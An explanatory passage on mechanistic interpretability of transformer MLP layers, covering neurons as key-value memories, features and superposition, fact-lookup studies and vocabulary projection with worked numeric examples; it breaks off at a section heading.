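# Catalogues of learned features in transformer MLP layers, and how features compose across depth

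## What an MLP layer does and what a feature is

A transformer is a neural network that takes a text and, at every point in it, assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Each is a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. The MLP layers hold most of the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a network computes its output from its weights and internal activity. Researchers in this field have catalogued what MLP layers respond to, starting with single hidden units and moving on to "features" extracted by separately trained dictionaries. The catalogues are relevant to the older question of whether a network builds complex features out of simpler ones, layer by layer.

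### Tokens, the residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of " antidisestablishmentarianism", which is split into the five tokens " ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism". The space before a word belongs to the token, so " cream" and "cream" can be different entries.

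The model looks up a vector for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for one block in two steps, which come to this:

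r (after the attention layer) = r + Attention(r at this and earlier positions)

r (after the MLP layer) = r + MLP(r at this position)

In these formulas, r on the right is the current value of the stream. The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales r before each layer. Layers only add to r, so after the last block it equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer. A final matrix turns r into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7 against any token whose logit is unchanged.

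Only attention layers can move information between positions. At each position, an attention layer computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP layer applies the same function to each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only after attention has brought it there. This follows from the architecture. The claim that attention fetches information and MLP layers process it is looser, and Barez and colleagues qualify it, saying that attention primarily routes and combines information, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

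### The MLP layer as a sum of neurons

Inside an MLP layer, one matrix maps r to a much wider hidden layer, usually four times as wide as the residual stream. A nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, and a second matrix maps the result back. Regrouped by hidden unit, the computation is a plain sum:

MLP(r) = Σᵢ Act(w_in,i · r + bᵢ) w_out,i + a constant vector

Each term is one neuron. The dot product w_in · r measures how far r points along the neuron's input vector, b is a bias, and Act is the nonlinearity. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector w_out by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. The simplest choice of Act is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. In work on transformers, "neuron"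 refers only to these hidden units, not to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, or 36,864 in all.

MLP layers make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). If the residual stream has d dimensions, an attention layer has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights, and an MLP layer has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d² weights. This count excludes the embedding table, which can be a large share of a small model's parameters. GPT-2 Small has about 57 million MLP weights, 28 million attention weights and nearly 40 million embedding weights.

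Many current models use a gated MLP instead. Barez and colleagues name SwiGLU, the version in Meta's Llama 3; Google's Gemma models use a close relative with GELU in the gate. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and it multiplies what they pick up:

MLP(r) = Σᵢ Act(w_gate,i · r) × (w_in,i · r) w_out,i

In SwiGLU, Act is the Swish function, x times the logistic sigmoid of x, which is another smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor has no nonlinearity and can be negative, so a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector. Anyone who looks only at the texts with the highest activations will miss the cases where the neuron subtracts it.

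### One neuron with numbers

As an invented example, a ReLU neuron could detect the phrase "ice cream". At the position of " cream", the residual stream already carries the current token from the embedding. It also carries the previous token if an earlier attention head has copied it over. Suppose r has a component of 1 along one direction when the previous token is " ice", and a component of 1 along a perpendicular direction when the current token is " cream". The neuron's input vector is the sum of the two directions, and its bias is −1.5.

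| Previous token is " ice" | Current token is " cream" | w_in · r − 1.5 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron is active only when both conditions hold. Suppose that at an activation of 1, its output vector raises the logit of " sundae" by 4. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron then adds 2 to that logit, which multiplies the odds of " sundae" by about 7.4. The same output vector can also raise the logits of " cone" and " parlour", and it can include a component that later layers use.

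No linear layer could compute this, because a linear function of the two inputs that gives 0 in the first three rows of the table must also give 0 in the fourth. A linear layer that promoted " sundae" after "ice cream" would also have to promote it somewhat after " ice" alone or after "shaving cream".

The neuron is less robust than the table suggests, because it works as an AND only while its inputs stay close to 0 or 1. If the component for " ice" were 2 instead of 1, the neuron would reach 0.5 without any " cream", since one strong input can produce the same sum as two moderate ones. A gated neuron handles this case better. With " ice" on the gate and " cream" on the other input, its activation is about 0.73 when both components are 1, and exactly 0 when either is missing, however strong the other is.

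A threshold can also limit how large a feature gets. For example, a direction might accumulate evidence that a text is Python code, but past some point more evidence should not change the prediction. One ReLU neuron can cap the evidence at 3 by subtracting any excess over 3, so that a level of 5 becomes 3. The input and output vectors of such a neuron point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues observed MLP neurons with strongly opposed input and output vectors, and suggested that they perform a kind of memory management by clearing old information out of the residual stream. Some neurons may therefore modify existing features without computing new ones.

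In a real model, researchers don't know in advance what a neuron does. A common first step is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the neuron's maximally activating examples, the passages on which its activation was highest. For the neuron above, these would be passages containing "ice cream". They would not reveal a weaker response to something unrelated, or show whether the model's output depends on the neuron. To test that dependence, researchers use ablation, which means setting the activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and running the rest of the model again. Zero ablation here would lower the logit of " sundae" after "ice cream" by 2. For a neuron whose activation is rarely near zero, the average is the fairer replacement, because zero would be an unusual value with its own side effects.

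### What counts as a feature

The *Explainer & Glossary* starts by loosely defining a feature as a property of the input that the model represents and that recurs across inputs. Its examples include "this text is Python code" and a number that stands for a group of people. Most work on MLP layers also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in an activation space. The activation vector is then roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. This assumption is natural because layers take their input from the residual stream through dot products, and a dot product with a direction recovers the strength of whatever lies along it.

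Barez and colleagues treat this linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They cite cases in which a model represents a concept on a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces, and their own definition requires only some geometric structure. Unlike the glossary's definition, theirs also requires that changing the structure changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect from the concept.

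A neuron is a part of the network that anyone can locate in the weights, while a feature is a hypothesis about what the activations represent. The *Explainer & Glossary* describes "one neuron, one feature" as mostly true of InceptionV1, an image classifier, but at best slightly true of transformers. There is some reason for features to align with neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the neuron axes among all possible directions. (The residual stream has no such preferred axes, since one could rotate it and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.) But many transformer neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal.

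Features may not match human concepts. People choose the labels, and a label can describe its feature poorly. The single concept "a hexadecimal character" may become sixteen separate features in a larger model, one for each digit. A model may also rely on properties that people have no word for. Finding one direction that works does not settle how the model represents a concept. For example, researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests along a single direction, but Barez and colleagues warn that other structures for refusal may exist alongside it.

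The most troublesome distinction is between a feature and something a probe can decode. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property. Just before the "ice cream" neuron, the residual stream contains the two components of the phrase, but no part of the model has combined them yet. A probe for the phrase would still score perfectly here, because it can combine them itself by adding the two components and applying a cut-off of 1.5. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is available. To show that the model uses it, researchers need to intervene, for example by removing the direction and observing the output.

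### Nanda's question and its four premises

Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 analysis and studied small models made of attention alone. They acknowledged that this left at least two thirds of a normal model unexplained, and probably more, since many attention heads interact with MLP layers. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's sequence of blog posts from the winter of 2022–23, proposed research to fill this gap and devoted its last part to the features that language models learn.

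Nanda started from the fact that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. He described image models as having early layers that detect edges and corners and later layers that combine these into curves and circles. His best guess was that language models do something analogous, mainly in their MLP layers. He then asked how true this was in practice, whether features correspond to neurons or to arbitrary directions, which features occur at which depth, and how small models differ from very large ones. Most existing studies were of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and few looked at models that generate text. Nanda knew of no published example of a fully understood transformer neuron.

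The tools have improved a great deal since. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Longer lists of features do not by themselves answer Nanda's question, though, because his picture joins four premises that can be true or false separately:

1. Features exist. The model represents reusable properties of its input in a form that one can locate and manipulate. If activations had no such parts, a catalogue would be a list of artefacts.
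2. MLP layers compute them. A feature appears after an MLP layer that was not there before it, and neither the embedding nor an attention layer supplied it.
3. Abstraction rises with depth. Features in early layers concern particular tokens and spellings, and features in later layers concern meanings or situations.
4. Later features are built from earlier ones. The model computes the abstract feature from the simple ones, and changing the simple ones changes it.

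The rise in abstraction across layers does not prove that later features are built from earlier ones. That inference would be nearly safe in a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, since a late feature could be made from nothing else. In a transformer, every layer receives the residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and all earlier outputs, and information stays in the stream until some layer removes it. A neuron in layer 20 may therefore respond to an abstract property while still working mostly from the raw tokens, without using the features that a catalogue lists for layers 5 to 19.

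We can test whether one neuron feeds another by examining their weights and intervening on the earlier neuron. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, because layers only add to the residual stream, multiplying an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights shows how strongly they connect. For example, if a later neuron responds to desserts, the dot product of its input vector with the output vector of the "ice cream" neuron might be 0.8. When the phrase occurs, the earlier neuron has an activation of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the later one's input. If ablating the earlier neuron also lowers the later one's activation, the later feature is partly made from the earlier one, which is composition in the strict sense. If the dot product is zero and no layer in between relays the signal, the later feature isn't made from the earlier one, even if their order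 suggests it. Composition also doesn't always produce a more abstract feature, since a neuron near the output might use the "ice cream" feature only to raise the logit of " cone".

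## Why MLP layers proved harder to read than attention

A single dot product can test whether one neuron feeds another, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing what both neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem for attention heads in very small models by multiplying out the weights until every term began at an input token and ended at an output token. Nothing comparable worked for MLP layers, and researchers have offered several reasons. The nonlinearity is the most obvious, but it seems to matter less than the difficulty of saying what any single neuron represents.

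### Where the algebra stops

Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer. W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the final matrix that produces logits. Each head h has an attention pattern A_h, which holds the weights with which each position draws on earlier ones, and a matrix W_h, which acts on the vectors that the head moves. Writing t for the input tokens and leaving out normalisation, the model is a product with one factor per layer:

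logits = W_U (1 + Σₕ A_h W_h) W_E t

Multiplying out the bracket turns this into a sum with one term for each route from input to output, which Elhage and colleagues call a path expansion:

logits = W_U W_E t + Σₕ A_h (W_U W_h W_E) t

The first term is the direct route from the current token to the next, and it covers pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each head's term contains a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. A second table gives the tokens that the head attends to. Together, the tables show patterns such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind in the weights.

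Now add an MLP layer after the attention layer. The input to neuron i, before its nonlinearity, expands in the same way:

zᵢ = w_in,i · W_E t + Σₕ A_h (w_in,i · W_h W_E) t

This shows how strongly each token pushes the neuron up or down, either directly or through a given head. The neuron's output is just as simple to read if no further layer follows, since each unit of activation adds W_U w_out,i to the logits. The activation itself, GELU(zᵢ), is harder to break down by token because GELU(x + y) does not equal GELU(x) + GELU(y). The "ice cream" neuron shows the same problem with a ReLU. No part of its activation of 0.5 comes from " ice" alone or " cream" alone, so the sum over routes stops at the neuron.

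Attention is also nonlinear, because A_h depends on the tokens through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns on a given text and held them fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. One could do the same to a ReLU layer by recording which neurons are active and holding that fixed. But freezing attention was worthwhile because the frozen pattern could then be explained using the table of token pairs. To explain why a given set of neurons is active, one would have to say what each neuron detects.

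Elhage and colleagues thought MLP layers might still be understood despite the nonlinearity. They proposed to work out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it and how later parts use it, as researchers had done for image models. They had reason for optimism because MLP layers are wide and the nonlinearity encourages features to align with individual neurons, but they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

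### Neurons with several meanings

This plan fails when neurons are polysemantic, even if every weight is known. Suppose the "ice cream" neuron also responded to closing brackets in computer code. A bracket would then raise the dessert neuron's input too. Either the dessert neuron's threshold is high enough that this extra input doesn't activate it, or other neurons cancel the input. Understanding the weight between the two neurons therefore requires looking at many other weights.

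The evidence that such neurons are common in language models is fairly good. In a note added to the paper in February 2023, Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote that MLP neurons are typically uninterpretable and cited work by Black and colleagues as significant evidence that typical ones are polysemantic. He also listed exceptions, including a neuron for the word "an" that Miller and Neo had identified. However, "unrelated" is a human judgement, and two responses that look unrelated may share a property that nobody has thought of. Polysemanticity also does not make neurons useless, and in 2026 researchers argued that they are workable units for tracing circuits after all.

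### Superposition

Superposition would explain why neurons end up this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature in advance. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is 0 with a probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

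h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features, in orthogonal directions, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are usually present, but stores more features than it has dimensions when they are rare. With five features and two dimensions, it stored two features on dense data, four at 80% sparsity (as two pairs of opposite directions) and all five at 90% (as a pentagon). Elhage and colleagues describe the abrupt switches between these arrangements as phase changes.

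For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Its corners are three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5, which is the interference, or how much one feature disturbs the readout of another. With the bias b at zero and active features equal to 1, the readouts are as follows.

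| Active features | h | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. When two are equally active, each reduces the other's readout to half its true value, and the ReLU can't correct this because both results are positive. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and all the readouts are zero.

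The triangle works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three is active with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), giving a squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability p³, giving a squared error of 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gave two features a dimension each and always output p for the third, the expected error would be p(1 − p). For p = 0.01, the triangle's expected error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times as large. For p = 0.5, the triangle's is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The triangle has the lower error when p is below 1/3.

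The hidden layer h in this network has no preferred axes, so it has no neurons that could be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, on the hidden layer, and trained models with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active 5 to 8% of the time, the five neurons stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. Other small networks computed absolute values in superposition, so superposition isn't limited to storage.

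It is less certain how much of this carries over to real models. The conditions do seem to hold, since most tokens are unrelated to any given person or topic, and a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions. The residual stream is also crowded. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to it as it has dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what generalises from their toy networks, and by 2023 there were competing theories.

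Besides sparsity, weight decay and correlations between features affect superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports toy-model experiments in which weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, was a good way to change the degree of superposition. In the 2022 experiments, two features that always occurred together sometimes merged into a single direction when space was limited, so a neuron that responds to two things might be storing one merged feature. Correlations also influence which features share a neuron, so different models may produce the same odd groupings. Finding a neuron again in a second model therefore doesn't show that it has a single meaning.

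If superposition is common in MLP layers, many features are spread over several neurons, and even a careful list of neurons will not identify them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to try to recover the directions that represent these features.

### Text cannot be adjusted a little at a time

Feature visualisation helps researchers study image models but works poorly on text. It starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise a neuron's activation, producing a synthetic image that can show what drives the neuron without relying on any collection of photographs. The method requires inputs that can change gradually, as a pixel's brightness can, but tokens are discrete. One can follow the gradient in the space of embedding vectors, but the result will usually lie between tokens, and the nearest real token may give a quite different activation. Trying every text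 is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

The lack of synthetic text is a real but partial obstacle. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) cites attempts by Poerner and colleagues and by Bäuerle and Wexler to generate text inputs for language models. Researchers can also edit a text by hand, for example by changing "ice cream" to "shaving cream", and watch the activation. But they need a hypothesis to choose the edit, and a column of activations does not supply one as a synthetic image can. Attention heads are less affected because their patterns at least show which tokens they draw on in any ordinary passage.

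### When the top examples mislead

Without synthetic inputs, researchers depend heavily on maximally activating examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how reliable these examples are. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and ranked them by how strongly they activated individual units. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with dates and described historical events. In a sample of novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each collection on its own would have supported a confident but different label for the unit.

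To see how common this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns. The samples were small, with 25 units, 33 random directions and 29 random sets.

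Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so each collection's top sentences come from a different region. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Finally, people are good at seeing patterns, and some annotators reported far more of them than others. A few unusual sentences repeatedly appeared among the top sentences, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them.

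These percentages do not apply directly to MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output at a special token that represents the whole sentence, not a hidden unit. Those coordinates are not preferred axes, so it isn't surprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. The warning about method still applies to hidden units, because a label based on the top ten examples from a single dataset may describe the dataset more than the unit. Some directions did track the frequency of particular words in all four datasets, so the illusion does not mean that every pattern is false.

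### An attempt to reverse-engineer a fact lookup

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain one MLP computation down to its neurons. They chose facts about people because a model usually can't retrieve them from one token. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, and only the combination identifies the basketball player. They had the open model Pythia 2.8B complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This filter may have let in some lucky guesses.

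Locating the computation went well. Counting layers from 0, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined names into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later heads, chiefly head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. Replacing this last stage with a three-way linear classifier made from that head's weights and the output matrix reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Also removing attention from layer 2 onwards and taking the readout after layer 6 still left accuracy at about 85%. For athletes with two-token names, the input to the five MLP layers was little more than one vector for the first name plus one for the surname.

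That left five MLP layers with a simple input and a simple output, and the team could not work out how their neurons get from one to the other. A natural guess is that each relevant neuron performs an AND on a first name and a surname and then writes out everything the model knows about that person. The Google DeepMind team called this single-step detokenization, and three results spoke against it:

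- The layers depend on each other. Replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with an average value clearly hurt performance, especially for the output of layer 2.
- Different facts use different neurons. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for the years in which he entered the NBA draft and played in the Olympics.
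- Most of the AND happens earlier. For each neuron that feeds the sport readout, the team took its average value for the full name, subtracted the averages for names that share only the first name or only the surname, and added back the average for names that share neither. An AND gate gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a linear sum gives 0. The neuron's own GELU produced a median of only 23% of this quantity, and the rest was already present in its input.

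The alternative starts from a difficulty with sums of names. For any neuron with input vector w,

w · (Michael + Jordan) + w · (Tim + Duncan) = w · (Michael + Duncan) + w · (Tim + Jordan)

If both basketball players on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the invented people on the right must exceed it too. The model might solve this by first scrambling each full name into its own nearly orthogonal code and then looking up the sport from the codes, which the team called hash and lookup. Under the pure form of this hypothesis, the early layers should contain no readable information about the sport. But a probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and the early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. A weaker version had some support, since the output of most of the MLP layers was 60 to 70% of the way to losing the sum structure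 completely, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

They did find one neuron, in layer 5, that was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, however, it was also active on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on " goal" in "football goalkeeping". So even this neuron is probably polysemantic, although the team did not investigate it in detail.

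Nanda and colleagues gave up on a full explanation and recommended treating such lookups as a black box and studying their output. Their failure is limited evidence about MLP layers in general, because they picked a hard case. No rule connects an athlete's name to a sport, so there may be no intermediate steps to find. A computation with more structure might be easier to follow. They also had only 1,500 facts from which to work out the roles of five layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

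Later work has not made MLP layers as easy to read as attention. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that factual recall relies on several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed MLPs, without training, that store chosen facts, but they still described the mechanisms of fact storage in existing language models as unclear.

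### Attention is less transparent than it looked

*Fact Finding* broke the attention part of the computation into understandable pieces, but not the MLP part. A handful of heads mattered, and their attention weights showed where each one attended. But this picture was somewhat misleading. The second to sixth most important heads owed much of their effect to the output of head 20 in layer 16, which they read and passed on. Several heads also attended to the start of the prompt or to a line break when they had nothing to retrieve, so a strong attention weight did not always mean a head was moving useful information.

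Even the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021 are hard to understand in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table linking attended tokens to predicted ones has 2.5 billion entries for a single head. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a very large database. The algorithm is clear, but the table has too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

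A second attention layer adds another complication, because the output of earlier heads can affect where its heads attend or what they copy. Induction heads, for example, continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Their attention patterns show which token they copy, but not that this choice depends on a head in the previous layer, which has marked each position with the token before it.

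Elhage and colleagues initially reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model drew on only one earlier head. After correcting a bug in the code behind that result, they found more interaction between heads, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

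## The neuron as a pattern detector that writes to the output

Researchers can't multiply the weights through a neuron, but they can study its input and output separately, by looking for the texts that activate it and working out how its output vector changes the prediction. The key-value account connects the two by treating an MLP layer as a memory made of pairs. A neuron's input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that the layer adds to the residual stream when the key matches.

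The idea is as old as the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the architecture in 2017, had already pointed out the resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). Earlier neural memories compared an input r with a set of keys and returned a weighted average of the values. Leaving out biases, an MLP layer does nearly the same:

Memory(r) = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ, where the weights p are the softmax of the products kᵢ · r

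MLP(r) = Σᵢ Act(kᵢ · r) vᵢ

The softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight on all the others. An MLP layer has no such constraint, so any number of its neurons can be strongly active together. The formulas don't determine what a trained model stores in its keys and values.

### Which texts match the keys

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined the MLP layers (also called feed-forward layers) of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 160 of 65,536 in all. For each sampled neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the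 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

Every neuron had at least one pattern, with an average of 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often shared their last word, and semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", whether the word meant football players or replacement goods. A neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that had no wording in common.

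A neuron in layer 5 shows that an early key can match a word regardless of its meaning. Of its 25 top prefixes, 21 end in "press", but some are about pressing a button in a video game and others about journalists. Two of the remaining four end in "switched", which has no obvious connection with either.

The percentages make these labels look like stronger evidence than they are. Only one person annotated each neuron, all the texts came from one collection, and there was no comparison with random directions. The BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues showed why the last two are serious weaknesses. Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on human judgement. For 1,600 neurons, they removed one token from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured the change in activation. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the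 last token was smaller in the upper layers. This fits a shift away from single words, although a neuron that detects a long fixed phrase would also depend less on its last token.

### What the values promote

To read a value, researchers project it through the final matrix W_U, also called the unembedding matrix. Each token t has its own row u_t in this matrix. If a neuron has activation a, its direct effect on the token's logit is

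change in logit of t = a × (u_t · w_out)

The product in brackets does not depend on the text, so one can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose the "ice cream" neuron has the output vector (2, 1, −1) in a model with a three-dimensional residual stream. At its activation of 0.5, it has these effects:

| Token | u_t | u_t · w_out | Change in logit | Odds against " the" multiplied by |
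|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sundae" | (1, 1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 |
| " cone" | (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| " the" | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| " hammer" | (−1, 0, 1) | −3 | −1.5 | 0.22 |

The activation changes the size of the effects but not the order of the tokens, unless it is negative, which reverses the order. The calculation leaves out the normalisation before the unembedding.

In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues checked whether a neuron's top token was also the word that followed its top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single example. The match was much stronger for some neurons. One in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of its top 50 prefixes continued with that word, including one that ended in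 "owing in large".

The projection works best in late layers because it captures only the direct effect of a neuron on the logits. A neuron in the last layer has no other way to influence the prediction. A neuron in layer 2 also supplies input to every later attention and MLP layer, and these may respond to directions that have little to do with output tokens, or remove what the neuron wrote. Geva and colleagues called it naive to assume that all layers work in the same space as the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still names this assumption as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. One remedy for the residual stream is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer and applies it before projecting. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) restricts that correction to rescaling and shifting each coordinate, so that the lens cannot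 learn to solve the task by itself.

A list of top tokens can also mislead, because even a random vector has one. A token with a long unembedding vector can score high without being well aligned with the vector being examined. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The token "fried" topped the list for one vector in layer 5, but the token's direction accounted for only 0.6% of that vector's squared length. The best-aligned token in the vocabulary would be expected to reach about 0.89% by chance.

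### Groups of related tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, added the comparison with random vectors that the earlier study lacked. They took ten output vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2 Small. Annotators looked for themes shared by at least four of each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. In the Wikipedia model, 55% of the tokens belonged to such a theme, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "which", "whose" and "whom", and another promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

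Most of the top tokens in GPT-2 therefore fitted no theme, though the annotators may have missed some themes because many tokens are rare words or fragments and they saw them without context. The themes appeared in every layer, including those where the top token had not matched the next word. Geva and colleagues took this to mean that the values represent general concepts rather than particular next tokens. An early neuron might then add words related to the current topic without predicting that any of them comes next.

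A model can put a token at the top of its prediction by raising that token's logit or by lowering those of its rivals. To compare the two, the 2022 study looked at the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When an MLP layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, the largest increase any of the ten made to its logit was 8.5 on average, and the mean change was 1.3. When a layer caused the leading token to drop, the mean change to that token's logit was only 0.1, so it mostly lost its place because other tokens overtook it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's logit. Under 2% of the output vectors accounted for these extreme effects.

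Geva and colleagues also intervened on the values by picking ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixing their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 21.7 to 25.3. When they selected the ten neurons by an automatic toxicity score instead of by hand, the share fell only to 52.7%. The experiment shows that the projection can identify vectors with a predictable effect, but because the activations were artificial, it doesn't show that the model normally uses these neurons to avoid toxic language.

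### Strengthening or removing a direction

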